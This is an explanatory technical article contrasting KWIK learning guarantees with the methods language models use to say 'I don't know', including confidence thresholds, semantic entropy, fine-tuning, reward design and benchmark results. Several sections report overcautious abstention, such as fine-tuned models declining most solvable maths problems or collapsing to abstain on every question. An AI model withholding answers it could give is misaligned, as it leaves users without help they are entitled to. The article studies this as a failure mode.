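# Why language models that say "I don't know" fall short of knows-what-it-knows guarantees

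## What does a knows-what-it-knows learner promise, and at what price?

A knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learner is a learning algorithm that predicts the value of an unknown function on one input after another, and may answer "I don't know" instead of predicting. It guarantees that with high probability it never gives a wrong answer, and that it answers "I don't know" at most a fixed number of times, whatever inputs it receives. Language models also sometimes answer "I don't know", usually because a confidence score falls below a cut-off, but this procedure provides neither guarantee.

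### Abstention, coverage, risk and calibration

Abstention means answering "I don't know", written ⊥, because the answer may be wrong. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent isn't abstaining in this sense, since it may well have the right answer. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), Chow was the first to analyse the trade-off between rejections and errors, in papers of 1957 and 1970 that let a classifier reject uncertain cases for a penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener later studied the same trade-off under the name "selective classification".

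An example illustrates the usual measures. Suppose a system gets 100 questions and computes an answer to each, along with a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be correct. 50 answers score 0.96, 30 score 0.8, and 20 score 0.5. The system answers whenever the score exceeds an answering threshold τ, here 0.7, so it answers 80 questions and abstains on 20. Of the 50 answers that score 0.96, 2 are wrong, and of the 30 that score 0.8, 6 are wrong.

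Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 80%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The joint error rate is the share of all questions, abstentions included, that get a wrong answer, here 8%. A system is calibrated if, among answers given with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. This system is calibrated on the questions it answers, since it gets 48 of 50 right at confidence 0.96 and 24 of 30 right at confidence 0.8. Raising τ to 0.9 would cut coverage to 50% and selective risk to 4%, which is the trade-off Chow had in mind.

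All of these are proportions over a batch of questions. With a selective risk of 4%, any particular answer could still be wrong. The KWIK guarantee covers every answer in a run, and it must hold even when an opponent picks the questions.

### The protocol

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set the problem up as a game between a learner and whatever supplies its inputs, called the environment. They analyze the environment as an adversary.

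1. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, which is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, and two small numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks a target function from H, as awkwardly for the learner as it likes, and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment picks an input x, again adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a value or ⊥.
5. If it outputs a value, that value must lie within ε of the target's value at x. A single miss makes the entire run a failure.
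6. If it outputs ⊥, it receives a label for x: the true value or, in the noisy versions, a random observation of it. Then play returns to step 3.

An algorithm is a KWIK learner for H if each run fails with probability at most δ and outputs ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times. Li and colleagues want B to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. The assumption in step 2 that the target belongs to H is called realizability.

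Here, δ bounds the chance of even one bad answer in the whole run, however long it lasts. A bound on the error rate per question is much weaker. For example, a system that errs independently on 1% of questions has about one chance in 23,000 of answering a thousand questions without an error.

The learner sees the true label only after abstaining, so ⊥ is also a request for a label, and the learner gets no correction when it answers. Abstention is also temporary. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that the KWIK model treats abstaining as a short-term action that occurs only finitely many times. The system in the example above could abstain on a fifth of its questions forever, but a KWIK learner that has used up its B abstentions must answer every later question correctly. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case in which an error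 carries an infinite loss and an abstention only a finite one (provided the learner sees a label in every round).

A coin shows where ε and δ come in. Suppose there is only one possible input, and the task is to state the probability p that a biased coin lands heads. Each ⊥ buys one flip. The learner abstains T times, takes the observed fraction of heads as its estimate, and answers with that estimate ever after. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the chance of missing p by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

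B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 abstentions. Making the failure probability δ ten times smaller raises the count only to 300, while halving the error tolerance ε raises it to 738.

KWIK draws on two older models of learning. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the learner first gets labelled examples from a fixed distribution, then has to do well on fresh inputs from the same distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary picks the inputs and the learner must answer every one. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, but not when the last one will occur. KWIK combines the mistake-bound model's adversary with PAC's ban on mistakes. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains that if a KWIK learner abstains at most B times, making it guess instead of abstaining produces a mistake-bound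 learner with at most B mistakes. The reverse doesn't hold, because a problem that can be learned with at most B mistakes may require more than B abstentions, sometimes far more.

### Why reinforcement learning called for it

Li and colleagues had a practical reason for letting an adversary pick every input. A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, so its own behaviour determines which situations it meets next. When the agent revises its estimate of where the rewards are, it goes somewhere else, and the inputs to its predictor change. A guarantee that holds only for inputs from a fixed distribution is therefore of little use, because there is no fixed distribution. Describing the distribution that actually arises would require modelling the agent, its predictor and the world together. A guarantee for arbitrary inputs holds without such a model.

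Algorithms of this kind existed before the property had a name. Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, separately estimates each probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. It marks each estimate as known or unknown depending on how much data supports it, and steers the agent towards the unknown ones. With n states and m actions there are n²m such probabilities, and each is a coin in the sense above. Running one coin learner per probability, with the permitted failure probability δ split among them, gives a total bound on the order of (n²m/ε²)·ln(nm/δ).

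In this setting, the agent treats ⊥ as a reason to explore, and because the number of ⊥s has a finite bound, this exploration eventually ends. This gives Rmax its own guarantee, a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is far from optimal. Outside reinforcement learning, *Reliable prediction*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, lists KWIK as one way to make a system flag cases where its predictions may be unreliable, so that people can gather training data for those cases.

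### Learning by elimination

The simplest general KWIK learner is the enumeration algorithm, which works for any finite H with noise-free labels. It keeps a version space V, the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every label seen so far. V starts as all of H. When an input x arrives, the algorithm evaluates each hypothesis in V at x. If they all give the same value, it outputs that value. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, receives the true label, and deletes from V every hypothesis that gave a different value.

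Li and colleagues show that it abstains at most |H| − 1 times and never errs. The proof is short enough to give whole.

*It never errs.* V starts as H, which contains the target by realizability. The algorithm deletes only hypotheses that contradict a true label, so it never deletes the target. Therefore, whenever all hypotheses in V give the same value at x, that value is the target's.

*It abstains at most |H| − 1 times.* The algorithm outputs ⊥ only when at least two hypotheses in V give different values at x. The true label can match only one of those values, so the algorithm then removes at least one hypothesis from V. Since V starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps the target, this can happen at most |H| − 1 times.

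The argument doesn't involve probability, and ε and δ are both zero for this algorithm. The result also doesn't depend on the order of the inputs or who chose them.

Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar. Among its regulars is one instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there, unless one particular peacemaker is there as well. The owner does not know who either of them is, and wants to predict from the group present whether there will be a fight. Take four patrons, a, b, c and d, and let the instigator in fact be a and the peacemaker b. A hypothesis is an ordered pair (instigator, peacemaker), which makes 4 × 3 = 12 of them. Three evenings are enough to settle the matter:

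| Group present | Pairs predicting a fight | Pairs predicting no fight | Output | What happens | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 4 | 8 | ⊥ | no fight | 8 |
| {a, c} | 3 | 5 | ⊥ | fight | 3 |
| {c} | 2 | 1 | ⊥ | no fight | 1 |

On the evening with a and b, the four pairs that predict a fight are those with the instigator in the group and the peacemaker outside it: (a, c), (a, d), (b, c) and (b, d). No fight happens, so all four go. The evening with a and c does end in a fight, and of the eight remaining pairs only (a, b), (c, b) and (c, d) predicted one. When c then drinks alone in peace, both pairs that name c as the instigator drop out, and (a, b) is left. The learner abstained three times, against a bound of 11, and from here on it predicts every evening correctly. (Most of the surviving pairs pointed the wrong way on {a, c}, so a learner that took their majority as its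 confidence would have answered "no fight" and been wrong.)

The learner can answer for some groups before it has narrowed the hypotheses to one pair. An empty bar and a full one are safe under all twelve hypotheses, so it answers for those from the start. With three pairs left, it can answer for nine of the sixteen possible groups, including b and d together, a group it has never seen. A learner that only memorised past evenings would have to abstain once for each group, which is 16 times in the worst case here and 2ⁿ times for n patrons. Enumeration abstains fewer than n(n − 1) times. With twenty patrons, that is at most 379 abstentions for enumeration and up to 1,048,576 for memorisation.

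The bound of 11 is loose for this bar. When a group of k patrons is present, k(4 − k) of the twelve pairs predict a fight, so the first abstention always removes at least three pairs. At most nine remain, which allows at most eight more abstentions, or nine in all. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give a condition under which |H| − 1 is exact for functions with two possible values: whichever hypotheses have been eliminated, as long as at least two remain, there must be some input on which one disagrees with all the others. An adversary can then choose such inputs so that each abstention eliminates only one hypothesis.

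Reasoning by elimination does not require a finite H, as enumeration does. In Li and colleagues' other example, an agent travels repeatedly across a small network of roads and wants the cheapest route. Each road has a known vector of three features, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with a fixed weight vector w, which the agent does not know. The true w is [1, 2, 0]. The agent takes the middle route first and learns that a road of type [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one of type [1, 0, 0] costs 1. It has never travelled a road of type [0, 1, 1], but this vector is the difference of the other two, so the agent can be certain that the road costs 3 − 1 = 2 under every w that fits the data. The vector [0, 0, 1] is not a linear combination of the vectors it has seen. The weights [1, 2, 0] and [1, 1, 1] both fit the data but give that road costs of 0 and 1, so the only safe output is ⊥.

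An ordinary regression might well settle on [1, 1, 1]. It would then estimate the top route at 14 and the middle one at 13, and take the middle route forever, although the top one really costs 12. The KWIK agent provisionally treats the unknown cost as zero, so it tries the top route and learns its true cost. Every ⊥ adds a vector linearly independent of the earlier ones, so with d features there can be at most d abstentions, here three, even though H contains infinitely many functions. With noise, more abstentions may be needed, and the bound Li and colleagues report for noisy linear regression grows roughly as d³/ε⁴.

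### The price

A KWIK learner can learn linear functions with relatively few abstentions, but for many classes that look easier, it has to abstain so often that the guarantee is of very little use.

Singletons are the simplest of these. Inputs are strings of n bits, and each hypothesis assigns "+" to one string and "−" to all the rest. A learner in the mistake-bound model can answer "−" until its only mistake reveals the positive string. A KWIK learner is not allowed that mistake. Until it has seen the positive string, any new string might be the positive one, so it must abstain. Sayedi and colleagues observe that an adversary can force 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions by presenting the negative strings first, after which the one remaining string must be positive. For n = 30, that means more than a billion abstentions to avoid one error. For this reason, Sayedi and colleagues allow a few mistakes in exchange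 for far fewer abstentions.

No learner that must never err could do better here than enumeration, which reaches its bound of |H| − 1 abstentions. The learner also gains little from each abstention, since the label it receives rules out only one string. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) object that KWIK bounds in general can grow as large as the set of possible inputs. For singletons the bound is just one less than that, so the learner is hardly generalising and is instead filling in a lookup table.

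Singletons also turn up inside more natural classes, such as conjunctions. A conjunction is a rule that is true only when every variable on some list is true, such as "has a fever and has a rash and has been abroad". A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "false" whenever it is unsure. It is then wrong only on inputs where the rule is true, and any variable that was false on such an input cannot be on the list. Each mistake narrows the list of candidates, and n + 1 mistakes are enough for n variables. Li and colleagues state that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions for the same class.

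The exponent comes from splitting the n variables into n/2 pairs and considering only the conjunctions that list exactly one variable from each pair, of which there are 2^(n/2). If an input has exactly one true variable in each pair, it satisfies only the conjunction that lists those variables. This is the same problem as the lock with n/2 bits, and the adversary can use the same strategy. With 40 variables, the comparison is 41 mistakes against more than a million abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues report the same difficulty for disjunctions, which need only one of their listed variables to be true.

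There is no finite bound for thresholds on the real line. Let inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let each hypothesis be a cut-off t that labels inputs at or above t as 1 and inputs below t as 0. By the usual measure, VC dimension, this is about as simple as a class can be. The VC dimension of a class, written d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it governs how many examples a learner needs when inputs arrive at random. For thresholds d is 1, because any single point can get either label, but of two points the lower one can never get 1 while the higher gets 0.

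This simplicity does not help a KWIK learner. After some labels have come in, the true cut-off lies somewhere between the highest input with label 0 and the lowest with label 1. An adversary picks its next input inside this gap, where both labels are still possible, so the learner must abstain. The label narrows the gap but never closes it, because there is always another real number between any two, so the adversary can repeat this forever. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a quantity that gives the exact number of abstentions and mistakes an adversary can force. For thresholds on an interval, this quantity is infinite, even if the learner is allowed any fixed number of mistakes.

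Finite precision, as on a real computer, makes the bound finite but still too large to be useful. For n distinct thresholds, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula gives n − 1 forced abstentions when no mistakes are permitted, which is over four billion for 32-bit numbers. The adversary forces this many by asking at the edge of the gap, where each label removes only one threshold. Questions about the middle would halve the version space each time, and the learner would finish after about 32 labels. A learner that could choose its own questions would ask about the middle, but a KWIK learner cannot choose.

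The same cautious learner, on the same class, abstains far less often when the inputs arrive at random than when an adversary chooses them. It still answers outside the gap and abstains inside it. After n random inputs, the next one lands in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier input on its side. All orders of the n + 1 inputs are equally likely, so the chance of that is at most 2/(n + 1). Goel and colleagues add up these chances over T rounds and get at most 2 log T abstentions on average, or roughly 28 in a million rounds, with no mistakes.

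The proof that enumeration never errs also depends on realizability, the assumption that the target lies in H, and no number of abstentions can replace that assumption. Suppose patron a is an instigator but the bar has no peacemaker, so a fight breaks out whenever a is present. When all four patrons come in, each of the twelve hypotheses places the peacemaker among them, so the version space is unanimous and the learner's first answer, "no fight", is wrong. Because the learner did not abstain, it gets no label, and the same mistake can recur every time the bar is full. The algorithm can discover that H is wrong only when the labels it does receive have eliminated every hypothesis. Li and colleagues ask that the bound on abstentions hold even when the target lies outside H, but they concede that the answers need not be accurate then, and they left adapting KWIK to such cases as an open problem.

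## How do language models decide when to say "I don't know"?

A language model has no version space, so it cannot hold back an answer until every hypothesis consistent with the data gives the same one. At best it has an estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Whether it should answer then depends on that estimate, how valuable a correct answer would be, and how bad an error would be.

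### The decision rule

Let a correct answer earn 1 − τ points, a wrong answer cost τ, and abstention earn 0. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected payoff of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds the answering threshold τ. Setting the threshold at τ means that τ/(1 − τ) correct answers make up for one error.

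At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so one error cancels the points from between five and six correct answers. The system should abstain at p = 0.8, where the expected gain from answering is −0.05, and answer at p = 0.9, where it is +0.05. At this threshold, the example system from the previous section answers only the 50 of its 100 questions with a confidence score of 0.96. It gets 48 right and 2 wrong, for a total of 7.2 − 1.7 = 5.5 points. If it also gave the 30 answers with a confidence score of 0.8, it would gain 3.6 points from the correct ones and lose 5.1 on the errors, a net loss of 1.5 points.

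Many systems use other payoffs, but each set of payoffs implies a threshold. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one costs b and abstention earns g, answering pays when

p > (b + g)/(a + b).

Ordinary exam grading gives one point for a right answer (a = 1) and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" (b = g = 0). The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The threshold approaches 1 as the penalty for a wrong answer, b, grows. Under KWIK, an error carries infinite loss, so a model should answer only when it is certain.

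How well the rule works depends on how accurate p is. Some methods compute a proxy for p and compare it with τ. Others train or instruct the model to abstain without producing a number.

### Scores computed from a single answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Long answers get low scores this way whatever their content, so one baseline in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead. This method needs no training data, but it does need the token probabilities, which Zong and colleagues had for only one of their three models. The score also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It was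 Paris", the score falls even though both give the same answer.

Kadavath and colleagues proposed a method called P(True) in 2022. A new prompt shows the model the original question and its own proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to the token "True". Unlike the probability of the answer's own tokens, this score is about whether the answer is correct, and it still needs no training data. Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better calibrated probabilities of this kind.

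Stated confidence is even easier to get. The user asks the model to write a number, such as "90%", next to its answer. This works in any chat window, even when the developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. However, the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its response, and nothing in ordinary training ties the number to how often the model is right.

Training can tie a model's stated confidence to its probability of being correct. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, RLCR, as a baseline. In RLCR, the model states a confidence q with each answer. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. For an answer that is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when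 q equals p, and both overstating and understating confidence lower it. This training needs many questions whose answers a program can check. After training, the user picks a threshold τ and ignores every answer with q below it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same question differently each time. If it has made an answer up, the answers will often disagree. Semantic entropy measures that disagreement. The procedure samples several answers, groups those that have the same meaning (two answers belong together if each implies the other), and computes

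SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C),

where the sum runs over the groups C and P(C) is the share of samples in group C. A variant adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them.

Suppose ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are four "Canberra", three "The capital is Canberra", two "Sydney" and one "Melbourne". The seven answers that name Canberra form one group, so the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If the two wordings of Canberra counted as different answers, the entropy would be 1.28. For ten samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, about 2.30, when all have different meanings.

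Computing the score requires no labelled data or access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation per question and a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. An entropy of 0.80 is not a probability, so choosing a sensible cut-off still requires some graded answers. The share of the largest group, here 0.7, can serve as a rough p, and the system would abstain at τ = 0.85. If all ten samples repeat the same mistake, the entropy is zero and the score does not flag the error.

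### Classifiers trained on graded answers

As a model processes a question, it computes long vectors of numbers, called hidden activations, that don't appear in its output. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To build one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, grade its responses, and train the probe to predict the grades. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a prediction of this type that the model makes from the question alone, before proposing an answer. Probes require graded answers and access to the activations, and they may not work on new kinds of questions.

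*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of signal can matter. They tested how well various scores separate answerable from unanswerable questions in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random answerable question gets a better score than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Across the ten models, semantic entropy averaged 0.53 and HaMI, a classifier trained on hidden activations, averaged 0.84. Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in this test because a model may well give the same unsupported answer to an unanswerable question every time, and because HaMI was trained on examples from the same datasets.

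### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024) builds the decision into the model's weights through fine-tuning, or further training. It checks the model's answers to the training questions against reference answers, then trains the model to express uncertainty on the questions it got wrong. The only data it needs are questions with reference answers.

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain far too widely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this training that counts a question as unknown if 256 sampled answers to it are all wrong. After fine-tuning on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%. Without the fine-tuning, it solved 83.0%.

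*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the division into known and unknown with a graded score. The base model answers each training question five times, with three new worked examples in the prompt each time, and another model marks the answers. The knowledge score KS is the fraction marked correct. Fine-tuning weights each question by (5·KS + 1)/6, so a question the model gets right all five times counts fully and one it never gets right counts a sixth as much. The weights are lower for less familiar facts because training a model to state facts it does not know seems to teach it to make things up. If the score is zero, the training text is the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. Five samples give only a rough estimate, because a question the model gets right 30% of the time still has about a one in six chance of scoring zero.

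On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the weighted method greatly reduced needless abstention. R-Tuning attached "I don't know" to 75.3% of the model's correct answers on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the weighted method did so for 21.6%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the figures were 44.4% for R-Tuning and 3.7% for the weighted method. R-Tuning's flags carried almost no information on MedQA, because 82.9% of flagged answers were wrong, compared with 80.3% of all answers. The weighted method's flags were more informative, with 91.2% of flagged answers wrong, compared with 81.5% overall.

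### Separate rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a list of questions the model can't answer. TruthRL gives a correct answer a reward of +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each training question, it samples a group of responses, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention becomes more likely, whereas a reward that counted both as failures would give the model no reason to prefer either. If the group contains one abstention and one correct answer, the correct answer becomes more likely. The method needs questions with reference answers and a judge (here another language model) to mark the responses.

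By the general formula, TruthRL's rewards imply a threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which imply thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. On CRAG's test questions, the three rewards work out as follows:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
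|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 84.6% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 76.0% | 19.4% | 25.5% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 15.8% | 23.8% |

Before training, the model had coverage of 92.3% and a selective risk of 47.1%, so all three trained versions are much better. They also differ from one another in the direction the decision rule predicts. But a model that obeyed the rule at a threshold of 0.75 would answer only when its chance of being wrong was below 25%, and usually that chance would be much lower. The trained model's selective risk of 23.8% suggests that it still answers many questions on which it should abstain.

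Arora and colleagues found that such training can fail completely. Their rewards are 1 for success, c for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting c from each gives the payoffs at the start of this section, with τ = c. With c = 0.4 and a standard training algorithm, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training question. Early in training, a model rarely succeeds, so abstaining earns more reward on average and becomes increasingly likely. Once one outcome has nearly all the probability, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others, and the model cannot recover.

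Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, is to maximise

(1 − c) · ln P(correct) + c · ln P(not wrong).

The first logarithm falls without limit as successes become rare, so the incentive to answer never disappears. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut a 4-billion-parameter model's joint error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

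That is a large improvement, but the answers are still unreliable. With 79.1% of problems wrong at the start, at most 20.9% were right, so at most 17.8% are right in the cautious setting. This means at least a third of the answers the model gives are wrong, while a strict threshold of 0.8 would allow less than a fifth. The logarithms may partly explain this. If attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability p below c, the objective is highest when the model attempts it a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, rather than never. At c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, that is 40% of the time.

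### Announcing the payoffs

I-CALM changes only the prompt, which lists payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". These payoffs imply a confidence threshold of 0.7 for answering. The prompt also contains an instruction to state a confidence and five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The method needs no training data and no access to probabilities or activations.

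Zong and colleagues tested I-CALM on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, to find out whether the abstention had prevented an error. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, with a selective risk (the share of given answers that were wrong) of 53.3%. With I-CALM, it answered 56.4%, and its selective risk fell to 35.5%. The model withheld 63.6% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19.2% of those that would have been right.

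Announcing a threshold of 0.7 did not make the model apply it, since doing so would have kept the selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) below 30%. For this model, ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top did slightly better, with a selective risk of 32.3%, although I-CALM did better on the two other models. Both methods were more dependable than only instructing the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, which cut coverage (the share of questions answered) to 29.0% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

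### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, ran the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. They gave 20 models over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask about a matter of taste. Others concern events after the model's training or leave out essential information. For example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made unsolvable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

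A response counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, pointed out missing information or declined to give a definite answer. This is broader than saying "I don't know" because it includes responses that give an answer but warn that it may be wrong. A small Llama model classified the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

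Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with too little information about the patient. Size hardly helped, as Llama 3.1 did about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did worse than ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even on mathematics, where the models often invented the missing information. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

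These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the reasoning. Standard reasoning training rewards only correct final answers. Arora and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train their model, but with a reward for abstaining. On AbstentionBench, the model's cautious setting reached an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate) of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. Its training included no unanswerable questions about history or medicine.

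### Where the choice happens inside the model

Kirichenko and colleagues also noticed that the reasoning models' written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the models still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem is unsolvable, yet the models fail to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model where this happens.

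Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that can begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", from all other tokens that can begin a response. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score for each. They subtracted the highest score among the abstention tokens from the highest score among the others. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the scores do reflect whether a question can be answered, but it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

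To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component that make up such a model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or shut them all. Most gates followed the pressure. The components whose gates did not follow it formed a "commit-abstain circuit", which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Components that favour answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and often act too late or too weakly to reverse the margin that has built up.

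Turning up the abstaining components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstention on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even turning them up a thousandfold did not eliminate the wrongful answers. Training a small classifier on the circuit's activity worked better, raising the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 percentage points and cutting wrongful abstention to 12.7%. So the models contain more information about answerability than they use. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same circuit reacts when a question has an answer and the model is about to get it wrong.

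### Frontier models in autumn 2026

The latest independent figures on ordinary factual questions come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. It covers law, health, business, software and other fields. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

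Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. This differs from both selective risk and the joint error rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. When the benchmark started in November 2025, the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The questions have changed since, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large. A low rate alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because the measure does not penalise a model for withholding correct answers. In an earlier edition, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

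Models that know more facts don't necessarily abstain better. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured, 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The change looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a better estimate of p.

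Which model does best depends on τ. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% of the questions wrong, a selective risk of about 24%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, a selective risk of about 7%. At τ = 0.5, the two are fairly close. At τ = 0.85, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 5 points per hundred questions and Fable 5.1 would score −8.5, worse than abstaining on every question.

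## How does a confidence score differ from ruling out every other answer?

On easy questions, a KWIK learner and a language model with an answering threshold may give the same output, but they answer for different reasons and with different guarantees.

| | KWIK learner | Language model with an answering threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Any sequence, even an adversary's, if the target lies in H | Questions like those on which developers checked the score |
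| Errors allowed | None in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ | A share of the answers, below 1 − τ if the score is calibrated |
| Number of abstentions | At most B(ε, δ) | No limit |
| Feedback after abstaining | The true label, or a noisy observation of it | Usually none |
| What justifies an answer | Every hypothesis that fits the data gives the same value | The score exceeds τ |

### Abstentions that never run out

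The limit on a KWIK learner's abstentions depends on the label that follows each ⊥. In the enumeration algorithm, each label removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with finitely many hypotheses can abstain only finitely many times. A deployed language model usually gets no label. If it says "I don't know" to a question about two medicines, the user looks elsewhere and the model's weights don't change, so it is no better able to answer the same question tomorrow. A user can paste the right answer into the chat, but that only helps for the rest of the conversation. Developers can supply labels by collecting the unanswered questions and training the next version on them, but this happens months later and with no bound on how many rounds it will take.

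Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, studied the reverse of KWIK's feedback, in which the learner sees the true label after answering but not after abstaining. One example is a voice assistant that abstains by asking the user to rephrase. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and the aim is to keep the total loss close to that of the best rule in a given set, so the learner can keep making errors indefinitely. A chatbot often gets less feedback than the learner in either setting, because few users report whether an answer was right.

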